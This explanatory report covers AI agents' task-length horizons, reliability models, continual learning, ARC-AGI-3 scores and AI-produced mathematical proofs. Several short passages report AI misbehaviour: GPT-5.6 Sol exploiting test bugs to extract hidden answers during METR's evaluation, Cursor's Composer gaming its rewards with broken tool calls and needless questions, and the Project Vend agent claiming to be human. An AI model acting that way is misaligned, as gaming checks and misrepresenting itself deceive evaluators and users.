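Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's results. An agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in human time, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in each minute. If h is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length t is

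S(t) = 0.5^(t/h).

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

If h is the 50% horizon, the horizon at any other success rate p is h × ln(p)/ln(0.5). The 80% horizon is 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon is 1/69 of it. An agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of about 5 hours, a 99% horizon of 14 minutes and a 99.9% horizon of 83 seconds.

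Ord took the model's good fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts, all of which must succeed, and that agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. The success rate of the people in METR's tests seemed to fall more slowly than agents' as tasks got longer. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on much longer ones, where a constant failure rate would give 6% or less.

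The table compares Ord's ratio with METR's estimates. The GPT-5 figures appear in a forum post by tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*.

| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% ÷ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-failure-rate model | any | any | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2025 estimate | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, March 2026 estimate | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
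| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | just over 1 hour | about 0.1 |

Ord's constant-rate model fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet well, but newer agents have much shorter 80% horizons than it predicts. Ord abandoned the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton fitted a Weibull curve, S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the length of the horizon and k sets how the failure rate changes during the task. The rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for most agents and 0.37 for people.

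This makes agents look better on very long tasks and worse on short ones. If k is 0.6, an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a 16-hour task has an 80% chance of finishing a 2.4-hour task, rather than a 5-hour one, and a 99% chance of finishing a 50-second task, rather than a 14-minute one.

But a failure rate that falls across many tasks may not fall within any one of them. Suppose half of all tasks are easy for their length, with a half-life of 100 hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of one hour. The agent succeeds on 75% of one-hour tasks. If every task had the same constant failure rate, the agent would then succeed on 5% of ten-hour tasks, but it succeeds on 47%, nearly all of them easy. The average failure rate seems to fall even though the rate within each task is constant. Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote. Zhao proves that curves like those METR and Hamilton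 fit can't rule out even a failure rate that rises during a task.

Repeated runs can help test whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If each task has its own constant failure rate, four runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a similar four-hour task. The task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row should then be a quarter of the length at which it has a 50% chance of succeeding once. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría that found this length was only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Taken at face value, this means the failure rate rises during a task, the opposite of Ord's later conclusion. However, the calculation assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a one-hour task, and Zhao's own experiments found that the same steps became harder in a longer task. So nobody yet knows how an agent's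 risk of failure changes as it works.

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks near its 50% horizon, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every such task had been a coin flip, six runs would all have had the same result on only 3% of tasks. An agent with a two-hour horizon is therefore less erratic than the compounding argument implies.

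### How long are the tasks that agents can finish?

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the 50% horizon was doubling about every seven months. Growth has since sped up. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November 2026 and added much longer tasks to the original suite. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that agents such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks agents can finish now doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year.

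The new suite is less precise than the original because most of its human times are estimates. But the original has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an already wide 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite has few very long tasks and that the model could already do most of its tasks.

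The trend is more certain than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

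A doubling doesn't always represent the same amount of progress, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) estimated how hard each of METR's 228 original tasks was for AI. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take people 30 minutes. So an agent could go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Agents passed the 30-minute mark some time ago, which makes their recent growth more impressive.

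In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam argues that METR's horizons greatly overstate what agents can do in real work. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of agents, Naam calculates that the 80% horizon on these internal tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also estimates METR horizons for the same models from their scores on an index of many benchmarks. These estimates are roughly 9 hours for OpenAI's models and 6 hours for Google's, which is 33 and 41 times as long as the horizons on internal tasks.

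Some of this gap comes from differences between the tasks. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR reports that agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic test scores it. Some of the employees' requests may also have been impossible, an objection Naam addresses. If a fifth of the requests at a given length were impossible for anyone, no agent could exceed 80% there, however reliable it was. Impossible requests can therefore shorten the measured 80% horizon.

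In OpenAI's data, success also varies widely with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded on 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that run models. If the 50% horizon is around two to four hours, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes is roughly a tenth of it, similar to the ratio for Claude Opus 4.6 in METR's tests. Both horizons may therefore be shorter on real work, while the ratio between them stays about the same.

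### Why nobody has measured a 99% horizon

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, although many jobs need at least that much reliability. To measure one, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 attempts in a row, so a hundred successes wouldn't establish a 99% success rate. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect agent would score only 98% and would appear to have no 99% horizon. Almost half the airline tasks in *τ-bench* contained such errors.

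The human times are another source of error. In a March 2026 note, METR estimated that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about three of the task's true length. METR relied on an expert's estimate when it had no usable timing, as for 29% of the tasks that Nguyen and Fithian studied, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of about four. If a task listed at 10 minutes really takes 40, an agent that fails it seems to have failed an easy task. METR's rough correction for these errors would raise 80% horizons by about 20% and cut the best agents' 50% horizons by about 30%, but the true effect could be zero or twice as large.

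The assumed shape of the curve matters too. METR estimates the horizon at a success rate p as

h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. This curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. When an agent occasionally fails one of them, the fitted curve becomes flatter, which lengthens the 50% horizon and shortens the 80% horizon. METR showed this by pretending that Claude Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. The improved results lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9 and nearly doubled its 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours. The ratio between the two rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.2, so the newer agents' low ratios may come partly from the method.

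At a 99% success rate, the choice of curve matters far more. Ord reports that Hamilton's Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, but the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long on the Weibull curve. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull curve but calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

A few tasks can also change the result considerably. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7. Almost all of the drop came from a few machine-learning tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks.

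Cheating also makes agents' horizons harder to measure, because an agent that cheats can pass a test without doing the job a user needs done. When METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon in June, the model often exploited bugs in the tests, in one case to extract hidden source code that contained the answer. The result depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts. METR had not detected cheating this often in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

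### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) treated compounding errors as an engineering problem in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). A model that got each move right 99.8% of the time would have practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

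The researchers gave each move to a fresh call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. The call received the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one, and returned one move and the new position. Because each call received so little text, earlier mistakes and long prompts couldn't affect it. The system repeated each call until one answer was three votes ahead of any other. It also threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were more likely to be wrong. The system completed the puzzle with no errors.

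If the wrong votes all go to a single rival, an answer with probability p of being right on each vote wins by a lead of k votes with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

If each vote has a 99.8% chance of being correct, requiring a two-vote lead at every move gives only about a 1.5% chance of completing the puzzle, while requiring a three-vote lead gives about 99%. Each extra vote added to the required lead allows around 500 times as many moves at the same overall chance of success.

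The lead needed therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, and the total number of calls grows slightly faster than the number of steps. At 99.8% accuracy, the puzzle takes a little over three calls per move, or more than three million in total. This advantage would quickly disappear if each call handled more moves. With 1,000 moves per call, only about 14% of calls would get every move right, so the system would need many more attempts to find the correct sequence.

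This result shows that small error rates don't put a fixed limit on the length of task an agent can finish. But the puzzle has several properties that most work lacks. The researchers knew the right method in advance and wrote it into the prompt. A short description contained all the information needed for the next call. Each move had one correct answer, so the system could count identical votes, and it could collect as many votes as necessary before making a move. A short computer program could also have solved the puzzle without a language model.

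METR means almost the opposite by a long task. It wouldn't count a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed. Nobody can list the steps of such a task beforehand, and a model call given only the current state would lack the history it needs. Voting also can't correct an error that the model makes every time, and it failed to stabilise the agents' orders in the Beer Game.

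Meyerson and colleagues' method combines general and targeted work. More computation improves voting on any task, but a person had to divide the puzzle and write the rule for each move. If agents learned to divide their own tasks well, the method would become much more general, though a mistake in the division would affect every later step.

### Are general methods behind the longer horizons?

GPT-4's 50% horizon was about 4 minutes. A working week is 600 times as long, and an improvement of that size would be hard to explain if each kind of mistake had needed its own fix. In METR's original data, the 80% horizon also doubled about as fast as the 50% horizon, every 213 days compared with 212. This is the best evidence so far that general methods can improve success at a stricter standard as fast as they improve average success.

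If horizons keep growing tenfold a year at every success rate, the constant-failure-rate model implies that an agent's failure rate on a given short task will fall tenfold a year, which adds one nine of reliability (for example, from 99% to 99.9%). With Hamilton's k of 0.6, the failure rate would fall only fourfold a year, and gaining a nine would take about 20 months. Either pace would be much faster than the rise in reliability that Rabanser and colleagues measured.

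But an agent can lengthen its horizon without becoming more consistent, by learning to do tasks it used to fail every time while still failing just as often on the tasks it could already do. The 80% horizon has the same ambiguity, because it too relies on average success across tasks. In *Claw-Eval*, newer models gained more in the tasks they could solve at least once than in the tasks they could solve every time. To separate new abilities from greater consistency, METR would have to report pass^k at each task length as well as average success.

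The growth also doesn't show which methods produced it. Companies have used reinforcement learning to train models on software tasks like those in METR's original suite, and have also improved their scaffolds. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes much of the progress in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning with automatic checks, and reports weaker results on tasks that need judgment. Progress on long tasks is therefore good evidence for general methods where automatic checks exist, but much weaker evidence elsewhere.

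Even in software, agents are not yet reliable enough to do much work unsupervised. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have a 99% horizon of 35 minutes if its failure rate were constant, and only about 2 minutes if k were 0.6. A company that needs 99% reliability would have to divide a 40-hour task into pieces that short and check each one before starting the next.

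## Can agents learn on the job?

Agents now adapt quickly within a task, and the best of them work out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person. But when the task ends, agents usually keep only what they wrote down. Researchers have found several ways to store an agent's experience in its weights. At least one company does this in a product, though it learns from all its users together rather than from one workplace.

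### What an agent keeps when the task ends

Suppose a new employee learns from one awkward meeting that the finance director wants to hear bad news by phone before it appears in a report. Nobody wrote this rule down, but the employee now follows it without thinking.

An agent could learn the same rule from its context window, without any training. If the window holds a transcript of the meeting, the agent can follow the rule for the rest of the session, but it keeps nothing after the session ends.

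The agent could also write "phone the finance director first" in a note and reread it at the start of each session. The note lasts, and a person can check, correct or delete it. But if the note leaves out the reason for the rule, the agent may not guess that the director would also want a call about a delayed audit. Chatbots' memory features work much like this. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that Claude stores information about a user in a separate database and looks it up when needed, while its weights stay the same.

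Finally, training could change the agent's weights so that it tends to phone first without reading anything. The change lasts and takes up no room in the context window. But people can't easily inspect or remove it, and it may alter the agent's behaviour elsewhere.

### The case for a new method

Dwarkesh Patel argued in a 2025 essay for his AI podcast, the Dwarkesh Podcast, that the lack of continual learning is a "huge huge problem". He had spent more than a hundred hours building language model tools for jobs such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips, and rated the models five out of ten. His human editors became very good because they noticed what the audience liked and adjusted how they worked. The models' suggestions improved after Patel rewrote a few paragraphs of a draft, but the improvement didn't carry over to the next session.

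Patel doubts that notes can fill this gap. He imagines a student who tries the saxophone once, writes down what went wrong and leaves. The next student reads the notes and tries, and so on. However good the notes become, he argues, no student will play well on the first attempt. He saw a similar problem in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It often undid an improvement they had worked out together, because its session summary left out the reason for the change.

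Playing the saxophone is an extreme case because it is a physical skill. The finance director's rule can be stated in one sentence. An editor's sense of which joke to cut falls between the two, and Patel's argument is strongest for jobs that depend on that kind of judgement.

Patel's view has changed little since December 2025, when he expected companies to make gradual progress but thought human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years (Dwarkesh Podcast). In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), he still holds that agents can't do whole jobs as well as people if they have to rely on notes between sessions. This is close to the view of some of AISI's interviewees, who thought AGI was impossible without continual learning.

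Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed founded the company Oak Lab to build agents that learn continually. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent, so an agent's picture of it is always approximate and needs constant updating. If they are right, even very broad training before release won't be enough.

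### Why new training can erase old skills

A company could keep training its model on each day's work. The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the model learned earlier.

A model with only two weights shows how this happens. It multiplies each of two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Both weights start at 1, so inputs of 1 and 1 give 2, which is the right answer to an old task. In a new task, inputs of 1 and 0 should give 3. Training on the new task alone raises the first weight to 3 and leaves the second unchanged, because its input is zero. The model now gets the new task right but answers 4 on the old one. Weights of 3 and −1 would get both right, but training on the new example alone cannot move the second weight to −1.

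Mixing old examples with the new ones lets training find that better solution, though the developer must keep the old data and use more computation. Another remedy, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In the two-weight model, if the penalty is as strong as the pressure to learn the new task, the first weight stops at 2. The penalty reduces forgetting here by limiting how much the model learns, which leaves it off by one on both tasks.

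Developers can also freeze the original weights and train a small add-on called a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. Removing the adapter restores the original model. Transformer reports that Google's Vertex AI service lets customers adjust Gemini models this way, so a business can already change a model's weights for its own work. But someone has to collect the examples and start the training, and adapters work better for small updates than for large changes in skill.

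Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting is. Sutton calls it "totally curable", while Transformer cites some evidence that larger language models may forget more than smaller ones.

### Could longer contexts and better notes be enough?

In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that broad training and learning within the context window "may just be enough" for AI that could transform the economy, though he wasn't sure. He gave the example of programming, where a new engineer might need six months to understand a company's code, but an agent can read the code into its context window and start work. He said that users of Claude Code seldom complained about its lack of experience at their company.

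Patel replied that programming is unusual because the code itself is a written record of what a new engineer needs to know. This point is central to the dispute because longer contexts and better notes can replace experience only if someone, or the agent itself, can put it into words.

What an agent learns on the job also has to fit in its context window. If the useful part of an employee's day comes to 30,000 tokens, a window of a million tokens, which several models now have, would hold about 33 working days. Six months would need nearly four million tokens. Amodei calls longer windows an engineering problem, and says models may do worse with long contexts if their developers trained them on shorter ones. But in Zhao's experiments, longer lists of data seemed to make the same steps harder, which suggests that a bigger window may not be enough if the model uses it badly.

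Others share Amodei's optimism. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argued on his blog Interconnects that developers only need to keep scaling current systems to get something "indistinguishable from how humans do it". *Prosaic Continual Learning* makes a similar case for long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation, though it only sketches the reinforcement learning it proposes and doesn't test it.

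Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, disagrees in a reply to Patel's 2025 essay on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing what went well or badly and adjusting, which is close to reinforcement learning. AI models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but he thinks these are differences of degree and are shrinking. He also guesses that ordinary fine-tuning with a little reinforcement learning would solve Patel's podcast tasks, and that for most useful work, something other than difficulty learning on the job holds agents back.

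Lambert and *Prosaic Continual Learning* predict that agents will manage without changing their weights, while Greenblatt expects familiar training methods to update the weights. Amodei allows for both. He said there was a "good chance" that a single model would be able to learn on the job within a year or two.

### Learning a game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation launched a direct test of quick adaptation in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of original games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The agent can press a few keys or click on a cell, but nobody tells it the rules or even the goal. It has to experiment to work out what each action does and what counts as winning. Later levels combine lessons from earlier ones. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them finished. People can solve most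 of the games in a few minutes.

The score rewards learning from few actions. For each level that an agent completes, it is

(h/a)²,

where h is the number of actions in a typical human solution and a is the number the agent took. An agent that needs twice as many actions as a person scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. Agents can earn slightly more than 100% on a level by beating the human figure, but not on a whole game. Later levels count for more.

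The table shows results on 55 games that the foundation keeps private, mostly from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% |
| 28 September | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% |
| 7 October | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.8% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
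| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

The best models went from near zero to a perfect score in eight months, although some smaller models still score near zero. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra at maximum reasoning effort used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and about half as many on average. It cost more than $300 per game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game before bonuses.

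These gains came from general-purpose models rather than systems built for the games. The foundation keeps purpose-built scaffolds off its official leaderboard because their benefits don't carry over. In its early tests, one such scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a purpose-built system that had scored 100% by the end of July, but only on the easier public games.

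Companies may still have trained their models on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened, intentionally or not, with the foundation's two earlier tests. Google's Gemini 3, for example, used those tests' colour numbering in its reasoning, though the prompt hadn't mentioned it. The designers made the private games unlike the public ones so that such training would help less. Training on close imitations would be targeted work, while training on a wide variety of games would be the kind of broad training Amodei has in mind.

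### When notes lose too much

The foundation also ran Astra with two kinds of memory. In one setup, the model kept only the notes it wrote. In the other, the software kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed the record when it grew long.

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Earlier reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
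| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

When Astra had only its notes, more reasoning generally helped, but even with the maximum it was far behind the version that kept its earlier reasoning and did no extra thinking. This supports Patel's point that notes lose something important, even in a game with fixed rules. It also supports Amodei's point, because a fuller record in the context window removed nearly all of the problem without changing the weights.

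The same effect explains part of the summer's rise in scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official setup, which discarded its reasoning after each action, and 38.3% when OpenAI ran it and kept the reasoning. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted such settings as fair because OpenAI hadn't developed them for the test and every customer can use them. Astra's further rise to 99.9% probably came mostly from improvements to the model.

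ARC-AGI-3 measures how fast an agent learns a new game, but not whether what it learned still helps it a month later. The memory tests that AISI names, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, cover longer periods, but a good score on them would show only that an agent can recall its manager's comments on a draft, not that its next draft is better.

### Agents in charge of a shop

Business trials last longer and are closer to real work. In *Project Vend*, the vending-machine trial that AISI cites, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, helped run the trial. The agent chose stock, set prices and dealt with customers. Anthropic later reported that it lost money partly because employees talked it into selling goods such as tungsten cubes far below cost, and that at one point it claimed to be a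 human wearing a blue blazer.

The Decoder reports that the shop became profitable in the second phase, after Anthropic added another agent as chief executive to set goals and approve strategies. Anthropic also switched to a newer model, rewrote the instructions and provided more tools. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that Anthropic made all these changes at the same time, so nobody can tell how much each contributed.

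Between the two phases, people studied the agent's mistakes and changed the system, so they may have done most of the learning rather than the agent. The improvement is therefore weak evidence that an agent can learn a business by itself.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project had led to AI-run shops and cafés by June 2026. In Vending-Bench, a simulated version of the business, some models build up substantial wealth over a year. To show that agents improve with experience, an evaluator would have to compare an agent that had run a shop for six months with a fresh copy that took over the same shop at that point. The difference between their subsequent results would measure the value of what the first agent had learned.

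### Models whose weights keep changing

Self-Adapting Language Models, a 2025 method, has a model write its own training material. Reinforcement learning then rewards the material that most improves the model's results once the model has trained on it.

*Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) tackles forgetting more directly. The model reads a stream of texts and stores each one in its weights, without going back to earlier texts. It learns which parts of its network to update. Its reward depends on both what it learns and what it forgets, which favors storing new knowledge where it will do little damage to earlier knowledge.

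Google's researchers borrow ideas from the brain. Their experimental model HOPE has "fast" weights that absorb new information immediately and "slow" ones that hold steady. In October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* introduced a sleep phase, in which a model consolidates new knowledge into longer-term memory. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) describes a test in which models learn to translate new languages one after another, which shows whether learning each new language makes them worse at the earlier ones. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, was unimpressed by the original HOPE results. He told Transformer that the method probably just made the model "forget a little bit less", and that people still had to feed it neatly packaged data.

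Fan, He and colleagues reported the most unusual result in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026). They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, access to its own weights and its graded answers to practice maths problems. They blocked ordinary training, so the model had to write code that changed particular weights and then test the effect. Its best edit raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% on 490 unseen problems. The original model sometimes got stuck, in one case repeating the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of tokens.

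The model withdrew its edits in five of the first eight sessions, which suggests some ability to recognise a bad change. The smaller models did much worse. The 2-billion-parameter version made no edit, and the 9-billion one submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. If the ability appears only in larger models, that is evidence for general methods. But each session began from the original weights, so later edits didn't build on earlier ones, and learning on the job would require that. The best edit also improved the model's general problem-solving but taught it nothing about a particular workplace.

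### Learning from customers

The coding company Cursor already updates its coding agent, Composer, from live use. It turns users' reactions into rewards for reinforcement learning and can produce a new version every five hours. Citing Cursor's figures, Daily.dev reports that users of Composer 1.5 kept 2.28% more of the agent's edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Cursor says that after similar training, an earlier model that suggests code as the user types made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

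Composer also learned to exploit its rewards. It sometimes made broken tool calls to avoid a penalty, and put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. An agent that learns from its users can pick up bad habits, so engineers have to keep watching for them and correcting the rewards.

Cursor's method pools everyone's feedback in one shared model. That works for habits most programmers like, but it can't easily teach the model that one company's finance director wants a phone call. A separate model for each customer could learn this, but would be less efficient to run. Patel explains that a server is efficient only when it handles many requests with the same weights, more than 2,400 at once for a model like DeepSeek V3. He estimates that serving a single user with a full set of personal weights might be less than a hundredth as efficient as usual. Small adapters could avoid much of this inefficiency.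 If they don't, agents that learn their users' ways are likely to reach large companies before individuals.

Frequent updates also make reliability harder to guarantee. An agent's weights may change the day after a company tests it. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi warned that safety tests done before such a change might no longer be valid. Patel suggests that governments inspect these models every month or quarter instead of relying on a single check before release.

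## Has scaling produced original work?

In 2025, AISI listed original insight among the abilities AI still lacked, and the agents that wrote scientific papers that year mostly reused old ideas. By December 2026, AI models had settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, at least one of them with an expert's guidance. So AI can produce new and valuable work. But people had posed those problems long before, and a computer could check the most important answers. Where checking is harder, progress has been slower, or at least harder to see.

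### From small improvements to famous problems

The results of 2025 were modest. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has a language model write programs that search for mathematical objects, scores the programs automatically and has the model improve the best ones. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), mathematicians tried it on 67 problems. It slightly improved the best known answer on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, said that an expert might have found any one of these results in a few months.

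In 2026 models began to solve problems that experts had failed to solve. *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes an agent that solved nine open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved another, on sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. Jared Lichtman, a leading expert on that problem, said the proof was from "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary collection of the most beautiful proofs. Lichtman's assessment is stronger evidence of originality than correctness alone, because it credits the proof with a beauty that proof checkers cannot judge.

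In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. This was only the second solution to any of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Quanta Magazine explains that the prize problem asks what happens when the forces on a fluid are smooth, whereas mathematicians had sometimes tried to make fluids behave oddly with awkward, artificial forces. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports rumours among mathematicians about the proof's origins, all of which OpenAI denied. Even when outsiders can check a proof, they can't easily judge how original it was, because that depends on what the model had already seen.

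OpenAI's next major result concerned multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers, an operation central to scientific computing. The method taught in school takes about n³ steps, and decades of work had lowered the exponent to about 2.37. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. OpenAI published the faster method in October, and outside researchers have since proved independently that it works. The proof that no method can do better followed in November. Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2, so the result can't simply have come from arguing for the accepted view.

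GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) covers OpenAI's claim that an internal model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture on 4 December. The model reportedly constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be matched to the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly.

Company announcements mention successes far more often than failures, so they are a poor guide to how often AI succeeds. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analysis by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, avoids this bias by ranking open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, mathematicians and AI resolved 32 in the six months to early December. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, and 16 times the pace of the best earlier year, when four were resolved.

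Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up only a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. One might suspect that AI mostly finds counterexamples, since the Poincaré result is one and a computer can search through huge numbers of objects for one that refutes a conjecture.

In early 2026, Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, told Epoch AI that AI's mathematical abilities could stay "jagged" for a long time, meaning strong on some problems and weak on others. The results since then are consistent with this, since a third of the top problems were solved within months and the rest are still open.

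### Who supplied the ideas behind the Riemann proof?

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given point can differ from its expected value.

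Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member asked an unreleased research version of Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis. Claude had not proved it by August, but it raised the proven minimum share of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros that lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Chinese news site Huxiu (2026) says this suggestion was a chain of "theta lifts", an established technique in number theory.

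A person chose the direction, and a model supplied a key step. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's comment that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The proof may therefore be largely a new combination of known ideas, which would fit the evidence that reinforcement learning helps models combine skills they already have. That wouldn't make the result less original, since many celebrated human proofs also combine known ideas.

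Torres also cites Konstantin Kakaes of Quanta Magazine, who points out that Alpöge worked with Claude for months, whereas most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. OpenAI's results are better evidence for general methods, because nobody steered the model towards each answer. They may still have taken a lot of computation, since a single prompt can start a long search.

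Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Romero (2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

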